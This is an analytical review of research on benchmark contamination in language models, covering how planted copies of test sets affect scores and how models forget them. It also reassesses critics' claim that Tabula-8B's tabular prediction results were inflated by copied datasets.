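In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of the MATH test set to training data. This test set has 5,000 competition problems, and a model must write out a solution to each. They trained models with 34, 62, 93, 153 and 344 million parameters on educational web pages mixed with 0, 1, 3, 10, 32, 100, 316, 1,000 or 3,162 copies. Each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which the Chinchilla rule gives as the best use of a fixed computing budget. The copies replaced other text, so the total amount of training stayed the same.

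The highest counts can't have fitted into every corpus. A replica has about 1.4 million tokens, so 1,000 of them would need 1.4 billion, about twice the 680 million tokens the smallest model was trained on. The highest count that fits into the corpora for all five model sizes is 316.

Scores stayed near the baseline up to about 10 copies and jumped to near the maximum at about 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

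To find out whether the models had learned any mathematics, Schaeffer and colleagues tested them on two altered versions of the problems, one reworded with the same numbers and one with only the numbers changed. No model trained on up to 316 copies of the originals scored above 0.04% (two of 5,000 problems) on either version, so the gains came from recalling the original text.

This result may not hold for larger models. The uncontaminated models also scored close to zero, so these models could not do competition mathematics. A model that understood the problems might recognise a reworded one and recall the matching solution.

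The length of the solutions, which range from 15 to 1,949 tokens, probably helps explain why so many replicas are needed. If a model recalls each token correctly 99% of the time, it reproduces a 15-token solution perfectly 86% of the time, but a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. Accuracy did fall as solutions got longer.

Accuracy also fell when the researchers raised the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. With 316 replicas, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the largest model's accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

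### What a single replica changes

Accuracy is a coarse measure, because a model can get better at predicting a solution long before it can write the whole thing. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore also measured the loss, which is the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct solutions, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Lower is better. For each number of replicas R, they fitted the equation

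L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)).

C is the computation used in training, roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The second term shrinks as C grows, at a rate set by α. E, called the irreducible error, stays the same as C grows, so it estimates the loss that an infinitely large training run would reach.

The loss E was 3.594 without contamination and 0.0347 at 316 replicas. A loss of 3.594 corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of e^(−3.594), or about 2.7%, and a loss of 0.0347 corresponds to 96.6%.

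Almost every model trained with even one copy had a loss below 3.594. According to the fitted equation, a model trained on a clean corpus could not reach a loss that low with any amount of computation. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore write that contamination can lower loss more than infinite computation would.

That doesn't mean a single replica raises the benchmark score. At one replica, the models still solved almost none of the problems.

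The figure of 3.594 is also extrapolated from five small models whose training compute spans a factor of about 100. Models that solve competition problems presumably assign the correct next token a much higher probability than 2.7%, so the true limit is probably far lower, at least for a corpus with more mathematics.

The lower loss also does not show that the models had memorised particular solutions. One replica gives a model 5,000 examples of the layout and notation of MATH solutions, and that alone should make other solutions in the same style easier to predict. Another of the paper's experiments supports this, because fine-tuning models with few or no replicas on MATH's separate training problems also lowered the loss on the test problems. To estimate memorisation fairly, the researchers would have needed to keep some MATH problems out of the replicas, and this design has none.

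### Multiple-choice tests need fewer copies

Bordt and colleagues used seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of a short description. They kept 10,000 questions out of the corpus and inserted others, with their correct answers, 4, 12, 36 or 144 times (the paper's results say 32 instead of 36). The table shows percentage accuracy for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

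| Parameters | Never planted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the largest model's accuracy by 15.6 points, and 12 copies raised it by 30.3. Bordt and colleagues estimate that one copy could add as much as 3 points for the 774-million-parameter model. In preliminary tests, a single copy often changed accuracy by one or two points, too little to distinguish from chance.

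The 350-million-parameter model and the largest model in the MATH experiment are almost the same size, and both trained on about 7 billion tokens from versions of the same collection of educational web pages. Twelve copies raised the multiple-choice score by 25 points, but ten copies had little effect on the MATH score. The difference is most likely due to the kind of test. To get a multiple-choice question right, a model only has to assign the correct answer a slightly higher probability than the others, so weak memorization can be enough.

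Wei and colleagues trained the Hubble models to study memorisation. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The researchers planted texts in the training data, including test questions, book passages and invented biographies, with 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies of each. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks, PopQA, HellaSwag and PIQA.

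A more sensitive measure is how often a model gives a planted text a higher probability than one the researchers left out. A model with no memory of the planted texts would do so about 50% of the time. The table gives this percentage for the models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Text | Parameters | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | 1 billion | 50 | 52 | 58 | 75 | 100 |
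| MMLU questions | 8 billion | 53 | 63 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Biographies | 1 billion | 51 | 56 | 70 | 93 | 100 |
| Biographies | 8 billion | 54 | 65 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

The larger model shows clear signs of memorisation at 16 copies, while the smaller one shows them only at about 64. These percentages measure familiarity with a text, not accuracy, so a model could show familiarity with an MMLU question and still answer it wrongly.

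Planting benchmark questions in the Hubble models' training data mostly did not change their accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark. Accuracy fell on WinoGrande, a test in which the model works out which of two people or things a sentence refers to.

### Later training can erase the gain

The experiments so far spread the copies throughout training. Bordt and colleagues also planted questions only early in training, between the 2.5 billionth and 5 billionth tokens seen by a 124-million-parameter model, and then continued training on new text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the planted questions at every number of copies. After about 12.5 billion, it no longer did, even on questions it had seen 144 times.

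Continued training on new text removed the effect on the loss, but repeated training on the same 100 million tokens left part of it.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a repeat of this experiment with a slightly different result. The gain again faded, but for questions with 144 copies it was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training. It was also significant for the questions with the fewest copies but not for those in between, which the paper attributes to differences between the groups of questions.

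Forgetting also occurs in larger models. Bordt and colleagues took partly trained versions of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and trained them four times on every question from four benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose by an average of 17 points. They then continued its normal training for 13% of the remaining time, which removed 87% of the gain. On two of the benchmarks, its accuracy was no longer significantly different from before, and on the other two, about 2 points of the gain remained.

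The 1-billion-parameter model forgot sooner. The larger model has 5.9 times as many parameters, and its forgetting curve closely matched the smaller model's when Bordt and colleagues allowed it 5.9 times as many tokens. The amount of new text needed to cause forgetting therefore seems to grow in proportion to model size.

Part of the explanation lies in weight decay, a standard feature of training that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. If the learning rate at step i is γᵢ and the decay setting is λ, the share of an old update that survives from step t₁ to step t₂ is

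w = (1 − γₜ₁₊₁λ) × … × (1 − γₜ₂λ).

With a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each training step keeps 99.997% of an earlier update, so about 5% of that update remains after 100,000 steps.

In their experiments, models forgot planted questions faster than this formula implies, and stronger weight decay made them forget sooner. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because models also forgot without it. Bordt and colleagues used the formula to conclude that, by the end of training, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data and Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, had probably forgotten the first 10%. The Llama figure depends on an assumed weight decay setting. Llama 3 405B may still have remembered much of the other 90%.

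The Hubble experiments confirm that timing matters. When Wei and colleagues planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they planted the same texts only in the last quarter, the model memorised them more strongly than when the texts were spread throughout training. Bordt and colleagues found the largest gains for questions whose copies happened to be spread most evenly, but they had placed all the copies at random throughout training, so the differences in timing were much smaller.

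Fine-tuning can also make a model forget what it memorized. Schaeffer and colleagues found that fine-tuning on MATH's training problems raised test loss for models trained on more than ten copies of the test set and lowered it for models trained on fewer. Forgetting the test solutions seems to have hurt the heavily contaminated models more than the extra training helped them.

### Does the count or the share matter?

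A hundred copies of MATH contain 140 million tokens. This is a large share of a small model's training data but a tiny share of a modern corpus such as Llama 3's, which has 15 trillion tokens.

| Training corpus | Tokens | Share taken up by 100 replicas | Replicas needed for a 2% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34-million-parameter model | 0.68 billion | 21% | 10 |
| 344-million-parameter model | 6.9 billion | 2% | 100 |
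| Large modern model | 15 trillion | 0.0009% | 214,000 |

If only the number of copies mattered, 100 would also push a large modern model's MATH score to near the maximum. But more than 200,000 would be needed if the effect depended only on the copies' share of the training data, and copying on the web could not plausibly produce that many.

The copies' share of the corpus can't be the only factor. Ten replicas made up 2% of the smallest model's corpus, yet its score stayed near the baseline, while the largest model's score jumped at about the same share. The multiple-choice results show this even more clearly. In Bordt and colleagues' table, the largest model's corpus is about 13 times the size of the smallest model's, so four copies of a question make up about one-thirteenth as large a share of it. Yet the gain rises from 5.9 points for the smallest model to 15.6 for the largest.

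Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. The difference came from model size, since the number of copies and their share of the training data were the same for both models.

The effect of a given number of copies also varies with the amount of training data. For the 124-million-parameter model, 12 copies added about 15 points with 2.5 billion training tokens and 18 points with 5 billion, but made no detectable difference with 37 billion. In the Hubble models, memorization from a given number of copies was weaker in nearly every task when the corpus was five times as large.

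Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar result on MATH when they trained some models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text without adding replicas. The extra text lowered the loss on the test problems for clean models but raised it for contaminated models, because the extra text diluted the replicas. This reversal began at 32 replicas for the 34-million-parameter model but at only one for the 93-million-parameter model.

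*The Contamination Paradox*, a 2025 workshop paper by Schaeffer and others, proposes that memorisation depends on both a model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and how much memorising the test set would reduce its overall training loss. Memorising a test set that makes up 2% of the corpus reduces that loss noticeably, but the reduction is negligible at 0.0009%. On this account, how strongly a model responds to a given share depends on its size.

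The number of repeats can matter even when the model and the repeated share of the training data stay the same. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at 10% of the training tokens and varied only how often each one occurred. The models did worst on new text at an intermediate number of repeats. For the largest model, the worst case was equivalent to losing about a third of the computing budget. These experiments measured general ability, not recall of a test set.

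For a fixed number of copies scattered through training, the number of training tokens per parameter seems to be a useful rough guide to their effect on scores. It takes into account that more text reduces the effect, that larger models memorize more, and that larger OLMo models forgot more slowly. The table applies it to three sizes of Llama 3, assuming each was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Multiple of the Chinchilla amount |
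|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 214 | 11 |
| Llama 3 405B | 37 | 1.9 |

In Bordt and colleagues' smallest model, 12 copies had no detectable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. By this guide, the 8B Llama model should have kept very little from a dozen scattered copies of a question, while the 405B model could have gained a good deal from them. This is a long extrapolation, since the 405B model has over 3,000 times as many parameters as that small model. It fits the MovieLens results, in which the 405B model reproduced far more film titles than the 8B model, though that gap could have other causes.

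Copies of a test set can have a large effect on scores if they come in the last stage of training, even if they are a tiny share of all the tokens. OLMo-7B gained 17 points from only four exposures because the researchers tested it straight afterwards.

### What carries over to altered copies of tables

These experiments mostly tested models on the exact text that had been planted in their training data. When the training data contains an altered copy of a table, the training text differs from the test text. The studies give conflicting evidence on how much this difference matters.

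Some of the Hubble results suggest that a small change in a question's format removes the benefit of having copies in the training data. Wei and colleagues planted some WinoGrande questions as completed sentences and others as questions with two options. When they tested the models on planted questions in the other format, accuracy was lower than on questions the models had never seen. For questions planted with two options and tested as sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose.

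In another experiment, the team planted only paraphrases of MMLU questions, and the models then did no better than chance on the originals. This is limited evidence that paraphrases don't raise scores, because the models had trained on only 100 billion tokens. Without contamination, even the larger of the two sizes scores only 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. A model this weak may be unable to connect a paraphrase with the original question. Spiesberger and colleagues, by contrast, raised scores by fine-tuning a more capable model on reworded questions.

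Of the texts in these experiments, the biographies most resemble table records. Each describes an invented person in short sentences giving their nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and identification number. With 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could pick a missing detail from a list of ten or more options almost every time if the prompt contained the other details. It did much worse when given only the name.

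The team also trained a model on biographies in which every copy stated the same facts in different words, and it still learned them. When the prompt included all the other details, the 8-billion-parameter model picked the right option 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt gave only the name, the model trained on reworded copies did better, at least for biographies with many copies. Varied wording may have taught it to connect the facts with the person rather than with a particular string of text.

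If the same is true of tables, altered copies could be more useful to a model than identical ones, and exact deduplication would leave the more harmful kind in the corpus. The effect would probably depend on the table. A row of Bitcoin prices has a date that identifies it, much as a name identifies a person, but a row of the Pima diabetes data has no such key, so a model would have to recognise it from a combination of ordinary numbers.

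The effect of additional copies also depends on the length of the answer. A table benchmark usually asks for a short answer, either a category or one of four ranges, so the multiple-choice results are a better guide than the MATH results. A few exposures might be enough to raise the score, at least if they come late in training. But a model that has memorised a closing price still has to work out which range contains it, and none of these experiments includes that step.

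None of these studies mixed copies with conflicting answers, which real tables can have. Someone may have swapped the labels, as in one package's version of the labour force survey, or adjusted a share price for a split. Results on WinoGrande suggest that memorising one version can lower the score on another. Each WinoGrande question has a partner that is almost identical but has the opposite answer, and the team planted only one of the two. The models did worse on the partners of planted questions than on questions they had never seen.

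It is also uncertain how quickly models forget tables. Bordt and colleagues warn that models may forget random strings and unique identifiers at a different rate from ordinary benchmark questions, and many tables consist largely of such values. The biographies contained random identifiers, but the Hubble team used encyclopedia passages and news sentences to measure forgetting during training.

The most direct test would be to put several identical copies of a table in one corpus and the same number of altered copies in another, train a model on each, and compare how well the two models predict the table's answers. The test would need to cover fine-tuning as well as pretraining. Llama 3's enormous corpus protects against a few early copies, but it would not protect against the copies in T4, because Tabula-8B trained on T4 last and no later text diluted what it had learned.

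## Were the reported scores of Tabula-8B inflated by copied datasets?

Gardner and colleagues presented Tabula-8B as a model that can make good predictions about an unfamiliar table from a handful of its rows. They tested it on 329 public datasets from five benchmarks and compared it with two established methods. XGBoost combines many small decision trees, and TabPFN is a neural network trained on artificial tables. When every method had the same 1 to 32 solved examples from a dataset, Tabula-8B was 5 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the other two. With no examples, when the other two cannot make predictions, its accuracy was 17 percentage points above random guessing.

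Gorla and Puduppully argue that these results probably don't reflect an ability to learn from new tables. They retested Tabula-8B on 165 of the datasets, all from UniPredict, and attributed its success to copied data, easy tasks and practice with the answer format. They chose Tabula-8B because its developers had released the model, its training data and the tests, which few other developers had done.

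### Scores on flagged and unflagged datasets

Gardner and colleagues had checked for contamination themselves by comparing column names, which flagged 102 of the 329 datasets as possibly present in T4. XGBoost learns only from the rows it receives, so copies in T4 couldn't have helped it. If copies had helped Tabula-8B, its lead over XGBoost should have been larger on the flagged datasets, but it was larger on the other 227. All the models scored lower on the flagged datasets. The number of matching tables in T4 also had no clear relationship with accuracy.

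Comparing leads instead of raw scores was sensible because the flagged datasets may be harder, but it doesn't account for differences in column names. Generic names such as "v1" are more likely to produce a match, and a language model can't use them to infer what a column means. XGBoost ignores names, so generic ones would reduce Tabula-8B's lead on the flagged datasets, which could hide a gain from copies. Gardner and colleagues suggest that Tabula-8B did better on the unflagged datasets partly because their column names are more informative.

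The check also put some datasets, such as the labour force survey, in the wrong group. Suppose that half the flagged datasets and a fifth of the others really have a copy in T4, and that training on a copy raises a score by 10 points. If Tabula-8B had trained on every copy, the flagged group would gain 3 points more than the other group. But it probably trained on only about 8% of them, so the difference would be about a quarter of a point.

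Chance alone would produce bigger differences. If scores vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

25 × √(1/102 + 1/227) ≈ 3 points.

The comparison is evidence against a very large effect, but it could not have detected a modest one.

Gardner and colleagues offer several reasons why copies might not matter. The best is that training covered less than a tenth of T4, so the model may never have reached a given copy. They also suggest that fine-tuning may be less prone to memorisation than pretraining. The experiments with planted questions suggest the opposite, because models best retained what they had trained on last, and Tabula-8B trained on T4 last. It also trained without weight decay, which removes one cause of forgetting. Another reason they give is that they shuffled the rows, which would stop a model from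 learning which row comes next but not from memorising individual records.

### Contamination among the highest scores

Gorla and Puduppully ranked the 165 datasets by Tabula-8B's accuracy on them and searched T4 for records from the highest-ranked ones. They report contamination in eight of the top ten.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Lift (points) | Found in T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundesliga football seasons | 100.0% | 41.2 | No match reported |
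| Women's labour force survey | 99.6% | 42.8 | All 753 records, with answers |
| Udemy online courses | 99.5% | 67.9 | No match reported |
| Peloton classes | 99.4% | 78.2 | No records, but a test date with its weekday |
| Bitcoin, 2014–2023 | 99.1% | 72.9 | Two sample days, with closing prices |
| Netflix share price | 99.0% | 73.5 | One sample day, with closing price |
| Bitcoin in US dollars | 99.0% | 70.7 | One sample day, with closing price |
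| Pokémon types | 99.0% | 85.0 | 98 Pokémon, with their types |
| "Yahoo" share index | 98.8% | 73.1 | One sample day, with closing price |
| Tesla share price | 98.8% | 72.1 | One sample day, with closing price |

The evidence is much stronger for some of the eight datasets than for others. The labour force survey is the only one for which Gorla and Puduppully matched every record. For the price histories, they show one or two matching days per file, which proves that some test records are in T4 but not how many. Price histories also make up 11 of the top 20 datasets, and Gorla and Puduppully treat the ones they did not document as likely to be contaminated too.

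The search did not systematically cover the lower-scoring datasets, so there is nothing to compare the eight datasets with. T4 may contain just as many copies of datasets on which Tabula-8B did badly. For instance, the Pima diabetes data is one of the most copied tables on the web, but the model's lift on it is only about 4 points. Searching for records from a random selection of high- and low-scoring datasets would show whether contamination is correlated with high scores.

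### Alpaca and the classification tasks

To find out what training on T4 had added, Gorla and Puduppully made a control model by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, the model Tabula-8B was also built from, on 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. None of the examples contains a table, so differences between this model, also called Alpaca, and Tabula-8B should reflect the training on T4. The comparison can't detect the effect of any benchmark data in Llama 3's pretraining, because both models share it.

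The table gives mean accuracy on UniPredict's 119 ordinary classification tasks, in which the answer is a category such as a type of weather. The first row is derived from the reported lifts.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Mean lift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common answer | 57.0% | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.7% | −9.4 |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | 1.6 |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 6.5 |

Gorla and Puduppully emphasise that Alpaca reaches 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy without training on tables, but always guessing the most common answer reaches 90% of it. Alpaca's lift over that baseline, which they recommend as the better measure, is only a quarter of Tabula-8B's. Training on T4 therefore added about 4.9 points on average.

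Copied datasets could explain Tabula-8B's lead over Alpaca, so Gorla and Puduppully removed five datasets that they regard as contaminated from the comparison. The lead fell only from 4.9 to 4.1 points, so most of it comes from datasets with no documented contamination.

Even the drop of 0.8 points has little to do with copied records. The five datasets are the Peloton classes, the labour force survey, the Udemy courses and two Pokémon tables. Tabula-8B led Alpaca by 78 points on Peloton, 29 on the labour force survey, 11 on Pokémon types and about 5 or less on the other two. Peloton therefore accounts for most of the drop, yet the search found none of its records in T4. The labour force survey and the Pokémon types together contribute only

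(29.3 + 10.8) / 119 ≈ 0.3 points

to the average lead of 4.9.

Gorla and Puduppully also write that eight of the ten datasets contributing most to the lead are contaminated. Their own scores for individual datasets don't support this. They seem to have reused the list of the ten most accurate datasets, half of which are price histories and so aren't among the 119 tasks. The six largest leads are:

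| Dataset | Most common answer | Alpaca | Tabula-8B | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peloton classes | 21.2% | 21.2% | 99.4% | 78 |
| Company employees | 15.0% | 10.1% | 53.7% | 44 |
| Pakistan intellectual capital | 65.0% | 28.1% | 64.9% | 37 |
| Indian Premier League cricket, 2008–2016 | 13.9% | 59.3% | 93.9% | 35 |
| German fintech companies | 36.2% | 52.7% | 83.2% | 31 |
| Women's labour force survey | 56.8% | 70.3% | 99.6% | 29 |

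On the Pakistani dataset, Tabula-8B did no better than guessing the most common answer, so it beat Alpaca there only because Alpaca did worse than this baseline. On the company, cricket and fintech datasets, Tabula-8B did much better than both Alpaca and the baseline. Gorla and Puduppully do not report searching T4 for any of these three datasets, so it may contain copies of them. Tabula-8B might also have learned from T4 how to make better use of what Llama 3 already knew about cricket teams and companies.

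### Alpaca+Q and the price histories

Alpaca's mean lift on the quartile tasks was only 5.6 points, compared with 34.0 for Tabula-8B. It had never been trained to choose between answers such as "less than 764.11" and "between 764.11 and 7697.92". Gorla and Puduppully therefore made a second control, Alpaca+Q, by adding 10,000 examples in this format from 20 of UniPredict's 46 quartile datasets. On the remaining 26, its mean lift was 25.8 points. Training on the format thus closed 71% of the gap with Tabula-8B without any training on T4.

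They then divided the 26 datasets into two groups:

| Group | Datasets | Tabula-8B's lift | Alpaca+Q's lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and financial | 12 | 66.1 | 48.2 |
| Other | 14 | 6.5 | 6.7 |

All of Tabula-8B's advantage comes from the first group, whose datasets are widely copied. Gorla and Puduppully conclude that contamination explains the part of this advantage that is not due to the format.

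The first group isn't quite what its name suggests. Only ten of the 26 datasets are price histories, and the reported averages match the individual scores only if the group also includes a table of medical insurance costs and a table of films. The insurance table is itself a contaminated test for Alpaca+Q, which had trained on four other entries that probably contain the same records. A more natural grouping gives these mean lifts:

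| Group | Datasets | Tabula-8B's lift | Alpaca+Q's lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price histories | 10 | 72.3 | 49.7 |
| Medical insurance | 1 | 40.5 | 58.0 |
| Other | 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 |

The pattern survives. Tabula-8B leads by 22.6 points on the price histories and by almost nothing on the 15 other datasets.

The near-tie on those 15 datasets is only weak evidence that training on T4 taught the model nothing general. With so few datasets, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 points behind Alpaca+Q to 4 points ahead. Several of the tasks may also be impossible, in which case they can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. One is to predict a store's sales from details such as its floor area. Tabula-8B scored 25.0% on it, the same as guessing, and XGBoost did no better with 32 examples.

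Contamination is only one possible explanation for Tabula-8B's lead on the price histories. Another is that Alpaca+Q had much less training on ranges. Its 20 training datasets included only two price histories, for gold and for the games company Roblox. Tabula-8B trained on about 24 million rows. If even a twentieth of them had a numerical range as the answer, it trained on 1.2 million examples, 120 times as many as Alpaca+Q.

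The two models' training also differed. Gardner and colleagues adjusted all of Llama 3's parameters, while Gorla and Puduppully used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and takes less compute. They point out that full fine-tuning could only have improved the control models, which would strengthen their conclusion about the format. But a better Alpaca+Q would also weaken their conclusion about contamination, because it would leave a smaller gap to attribute to copied datasets.

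The two Bitcoin files are a useful check because they cover mostly the same days and should have mostly the same copies in T4. Tabula-8B scored 99.1% on one and 99.0% on the other, while Alpaca+Q scored 82.9% and 66.5%. Tabula-8B's lead was therefore 16 points on the first file and 33 on the second, a difference that copies in T4 can't explain. The lead seems to depend heavily on how well Alpaca+Q does on a particular file. Seven of the ten price histories also cover only three assets, with three files for Tesla, two for Netflix and two for Bitcoin.

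### Answers contained in the inputs

In the price histories, the correct answer is usually the range that contains the adjusted close, so a short program could pick that range and get nearly every answer right without any training.

XGBoost's scores confirm that the inputs are enough to predict the answers. Gardner and colleagues report results for each dataset with different numbers of solved examples. The table compares Tabula-8B with XGBoost on some of the datasets discussed above and on a task of telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones.

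| Dataset | Tabula-8B: no examples | Tabula-8B: 4 | Tabula-8B: 32 | XGBoost: 4 | XGBoost: 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin, 2014–2023 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 24.7% | 89.9% |
| Tesla, 2010–2020 | 99.2% | 98.4% | 100.0% | 24.4% | 90.7% |
| Women's labour force survey | 89.1% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 50.8% | 98.6% |
| Mushrooms | 55.5% | 73.4% | 96.1% | 50.2% | 95.2% |
| Pokémon types | 97.7% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 6.0% | 12.8% |
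| Peloton classes | 98.4% | 99.2% | 100.0% | 15.1% | 16.4% |

With 32 examples, Tabula-8B averaged 98.5% on nine of the price histories and XGBoost averaged 89.5%. XGBoost can't have memorized any of the prices beforehand, so memorization is needed to explain at most the 9-point difference.

Part of that difference has a simpler cause. Tabula-8B can read the boundaries of the ranges in its prompt, but XGBoost treats the ranges as four labels and has to work out the boundaries from its examples. Suppose XGBoost used the adjusted close perfectly and put each boundary halfway between the nearest prices on either side. With n examples, it would still misplace an average of 1/(2n) of the days at each of the three boundaries. For 32 examples, the expected error is

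3 / (2 × 32) ≈ 4.7%.

About half of Tabula-8B's lead could therefore come from having the boundaries in its prompt.

With only four examples, XGBoost does no better than guessing, and Tabula-8B's lead on the same nine price histories grows to 74 points. These nine datasets make up about 5% of UniPredict's 169 but would add nearly 4 points to Tabula-8B's average lead over XGBoost. A model could gain those points without memorising any prices.

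The hours column in the labour force survey also reveals the answers. According to R Documentation, 428 of the 753 women worked a positive number of hours, a share equal to the benchmark's majority-class baseline of 56.8%. Checking whether the hours are above zero is therefore enough to answer all 753 questions correctly. XGBoost got 98.6% right after 32 examples. Tabula-8B's accuracy rose from 89.1% with no examples to 99.2% with four, which suggests that it learned the rule from the examples, although they might also have helped it recognise the dataset. It probably didn't learn the rule from the copy in T4, which apparently has no hours column.

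The shortcut could produce the high score without memorisation, but Tabula-8B may not have used it. Alpaca scored only 70.3% on the same prompts, and Alpaca+Q 89.2%. One test would be to remove the columns that reveal the answer (the row number, the hours and both wages). A model that had memorised the survey could still identify most of the women by their age, education and family income, while one that relied on the shortcut would do much worse.

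Gardner and colleagues ran a related experiment on 32 randomly chosen datasets to test whether Tabula-8B was fragile, not whether it had memorised its test datasets. When they removed up to five of the most informative columns, its accuracy fell at a rate similar to or slower than XGBoost's. A random sample of 32 would include only about one of the ten highest-scoring datasets.

They also replaced UniPredict's column names with "X1", "X2" and so on. This lowered Tabula-8B's accuracy by 3 to 5 points with 16 examples and hardly at all with 32, so the model can't depend on column names to recognise most of these datasets. But it could still recognise some by their values, since a date and an opening price are enough to identify a day of Bitcoin trading.

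The mushroom results are better evidence of learning. Tabula-8B started near chance and reached 96.1% with 32 examples, about the same as XGBoost. If it had been recalling memorised answers, it should have done well from the start.

### Pokémon types

XGBoost scored only 12.8% on the Pokémon task after 32 examples, so a Pokémon's battle statistics reveal little about its type. A model has to know the type already or guess it from the name. Tabula-8B scored 97.7% with no examples, and it could have learned the types from the copies in T4, among other places.

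Gorla and Puduppully found all 98 Pokémon that Alpaca got wrong in T4, and suggest that memorising T4 may explain Tabula-8B's advantage on them. But they didn't look for the Pokémon that Alpaca got right. T4 very probably contains those too. If so, being in T4 doesn't explain why Alpaca got some Pokémon wrong and others right.

The other models' scores suggest that most of the knowledge came from Llama 3:

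| Model | Trained on T4? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No | 67.7% |
| Alpaca | No | 88.2% |
| Alpaca+Q | No | 96.8% |
| Tabula-8B | Yes | 99.0% |

Extra practice on 20 datasets, none of them about Pokémon, raised Alpaca+Q's score almost 9 points above Alpaca's. The practice probably made the model better at using information from its earlier training. That leaves about 2 points that could be due to T4. The task is still a poor test of whether a model can learn from a new table, because it mainly measures knowledge of a popular game.

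The Udemy task has a similar weakness. The model must assign each course to one of four subjects, and the course title usually reveals the subject. Alpaca scored 94.2% on it, and Gorla and Puduppully say it is probably a text classification task that a pretrained language model can solve.

### How much each problem could have added

Tabula-8B's mean accuracy on the 165 datasets is 63.4%. Always guessing each dataset's most common answer gives a mean of 48.7%, and Tabula-8B did no better than this baseline on 65 of the datasets. Leaving out the baseline makes the model look more capable than it is. On the stroke dataset, for example, its accuracy with no examples was 94.5%, which is 44.5 points above random guessing between two answers but slightly below the baseline.

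The missing baseline inflates the lead over XGBoost much less, because XGBoost also benefits when one answer is very common. With 32 examples from the same stroke dataset, XGBoost scored 95.0% and Tabula-8B 94.5%. The criticism therefore applies more to the claim about random guessing than to the claim of a 5- to 15-point advantage.

Easy tasks matter more. The table divides the mean lift of 14.6 points among the three types of task.

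| Type of task | Datasets | Mean lift (points) | Share of total lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartile | 46 | 35.6 | 68% |
| More than two categories | 55 | 10.9 | 25% |
| Two categories | 64 | 2.7 | 7% |

A third of the lift comes from tasks other than quartile tasks, so Gorla and Puduppully go too far in writing that quartile tasks are entirely responsible for the strong average. However, a few datasets with very high scores supply much of that third. Eleven price histories account for another third of the lift. Without them, the mean lift would fall from 14.6 to about 10.5 points.

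The documented copies in T4 could have added much less. Alpaca+Q never trained on T4, so its scores are a rough guide to how Tabula-8B would have done without the copies. Suppose that contamination explains Tabula-8B's entire lead over Alpaca+Q on the 11 price histories, the labour force survey, the Pokémon types and the Peloton classes. Alpaca+Q has no test score for Roblox, which was in its training data, so assume the same lead there as on the other ten price histories. The effect on the average is then

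(11 × 22.6 + 10.4 + 2.2 + 5.2) / 165 ≈ 1.6 points.

This would reduce Tabula-8B's mean accuracy from 63.4% to about 61.8%. The estimate probably overstates the effect of contamination, because it attributes the whole lead to contamination when some of it probably comes from more practice with ranges. Using plain Alpaca for the comparison would raise the estimate to 4.8 points, but would count Alpaca's trouble with the answer format as contamination.

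The true effect could be larger than 1.6 points. Most of UniPredict's datasets have not been searched for copies, and neither have the other four benchmarks. Copies in Llama 3's pretraining data may also have raised the scores of both Tabula-8B and Alpaca+Q. Gardner and colleagues tested the original Llama 3 partly to control for this, but it often failed to give a usable answer. It scored between 0% and 24.4% on the ten price histories, so it could have memorized many of the prices without being able to give them in a usable answer.

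### Later evidence

Gardner and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and no other group seems to have re-evaluated Tabula-8B. Gorla and Puduppully also reviewed five other well-known papers on using language models and related methods to make predictions from tabular data. None reported a majority-class baseline or checked for contamination, so the paper on Tabula-8B was more careful than most in this respect.

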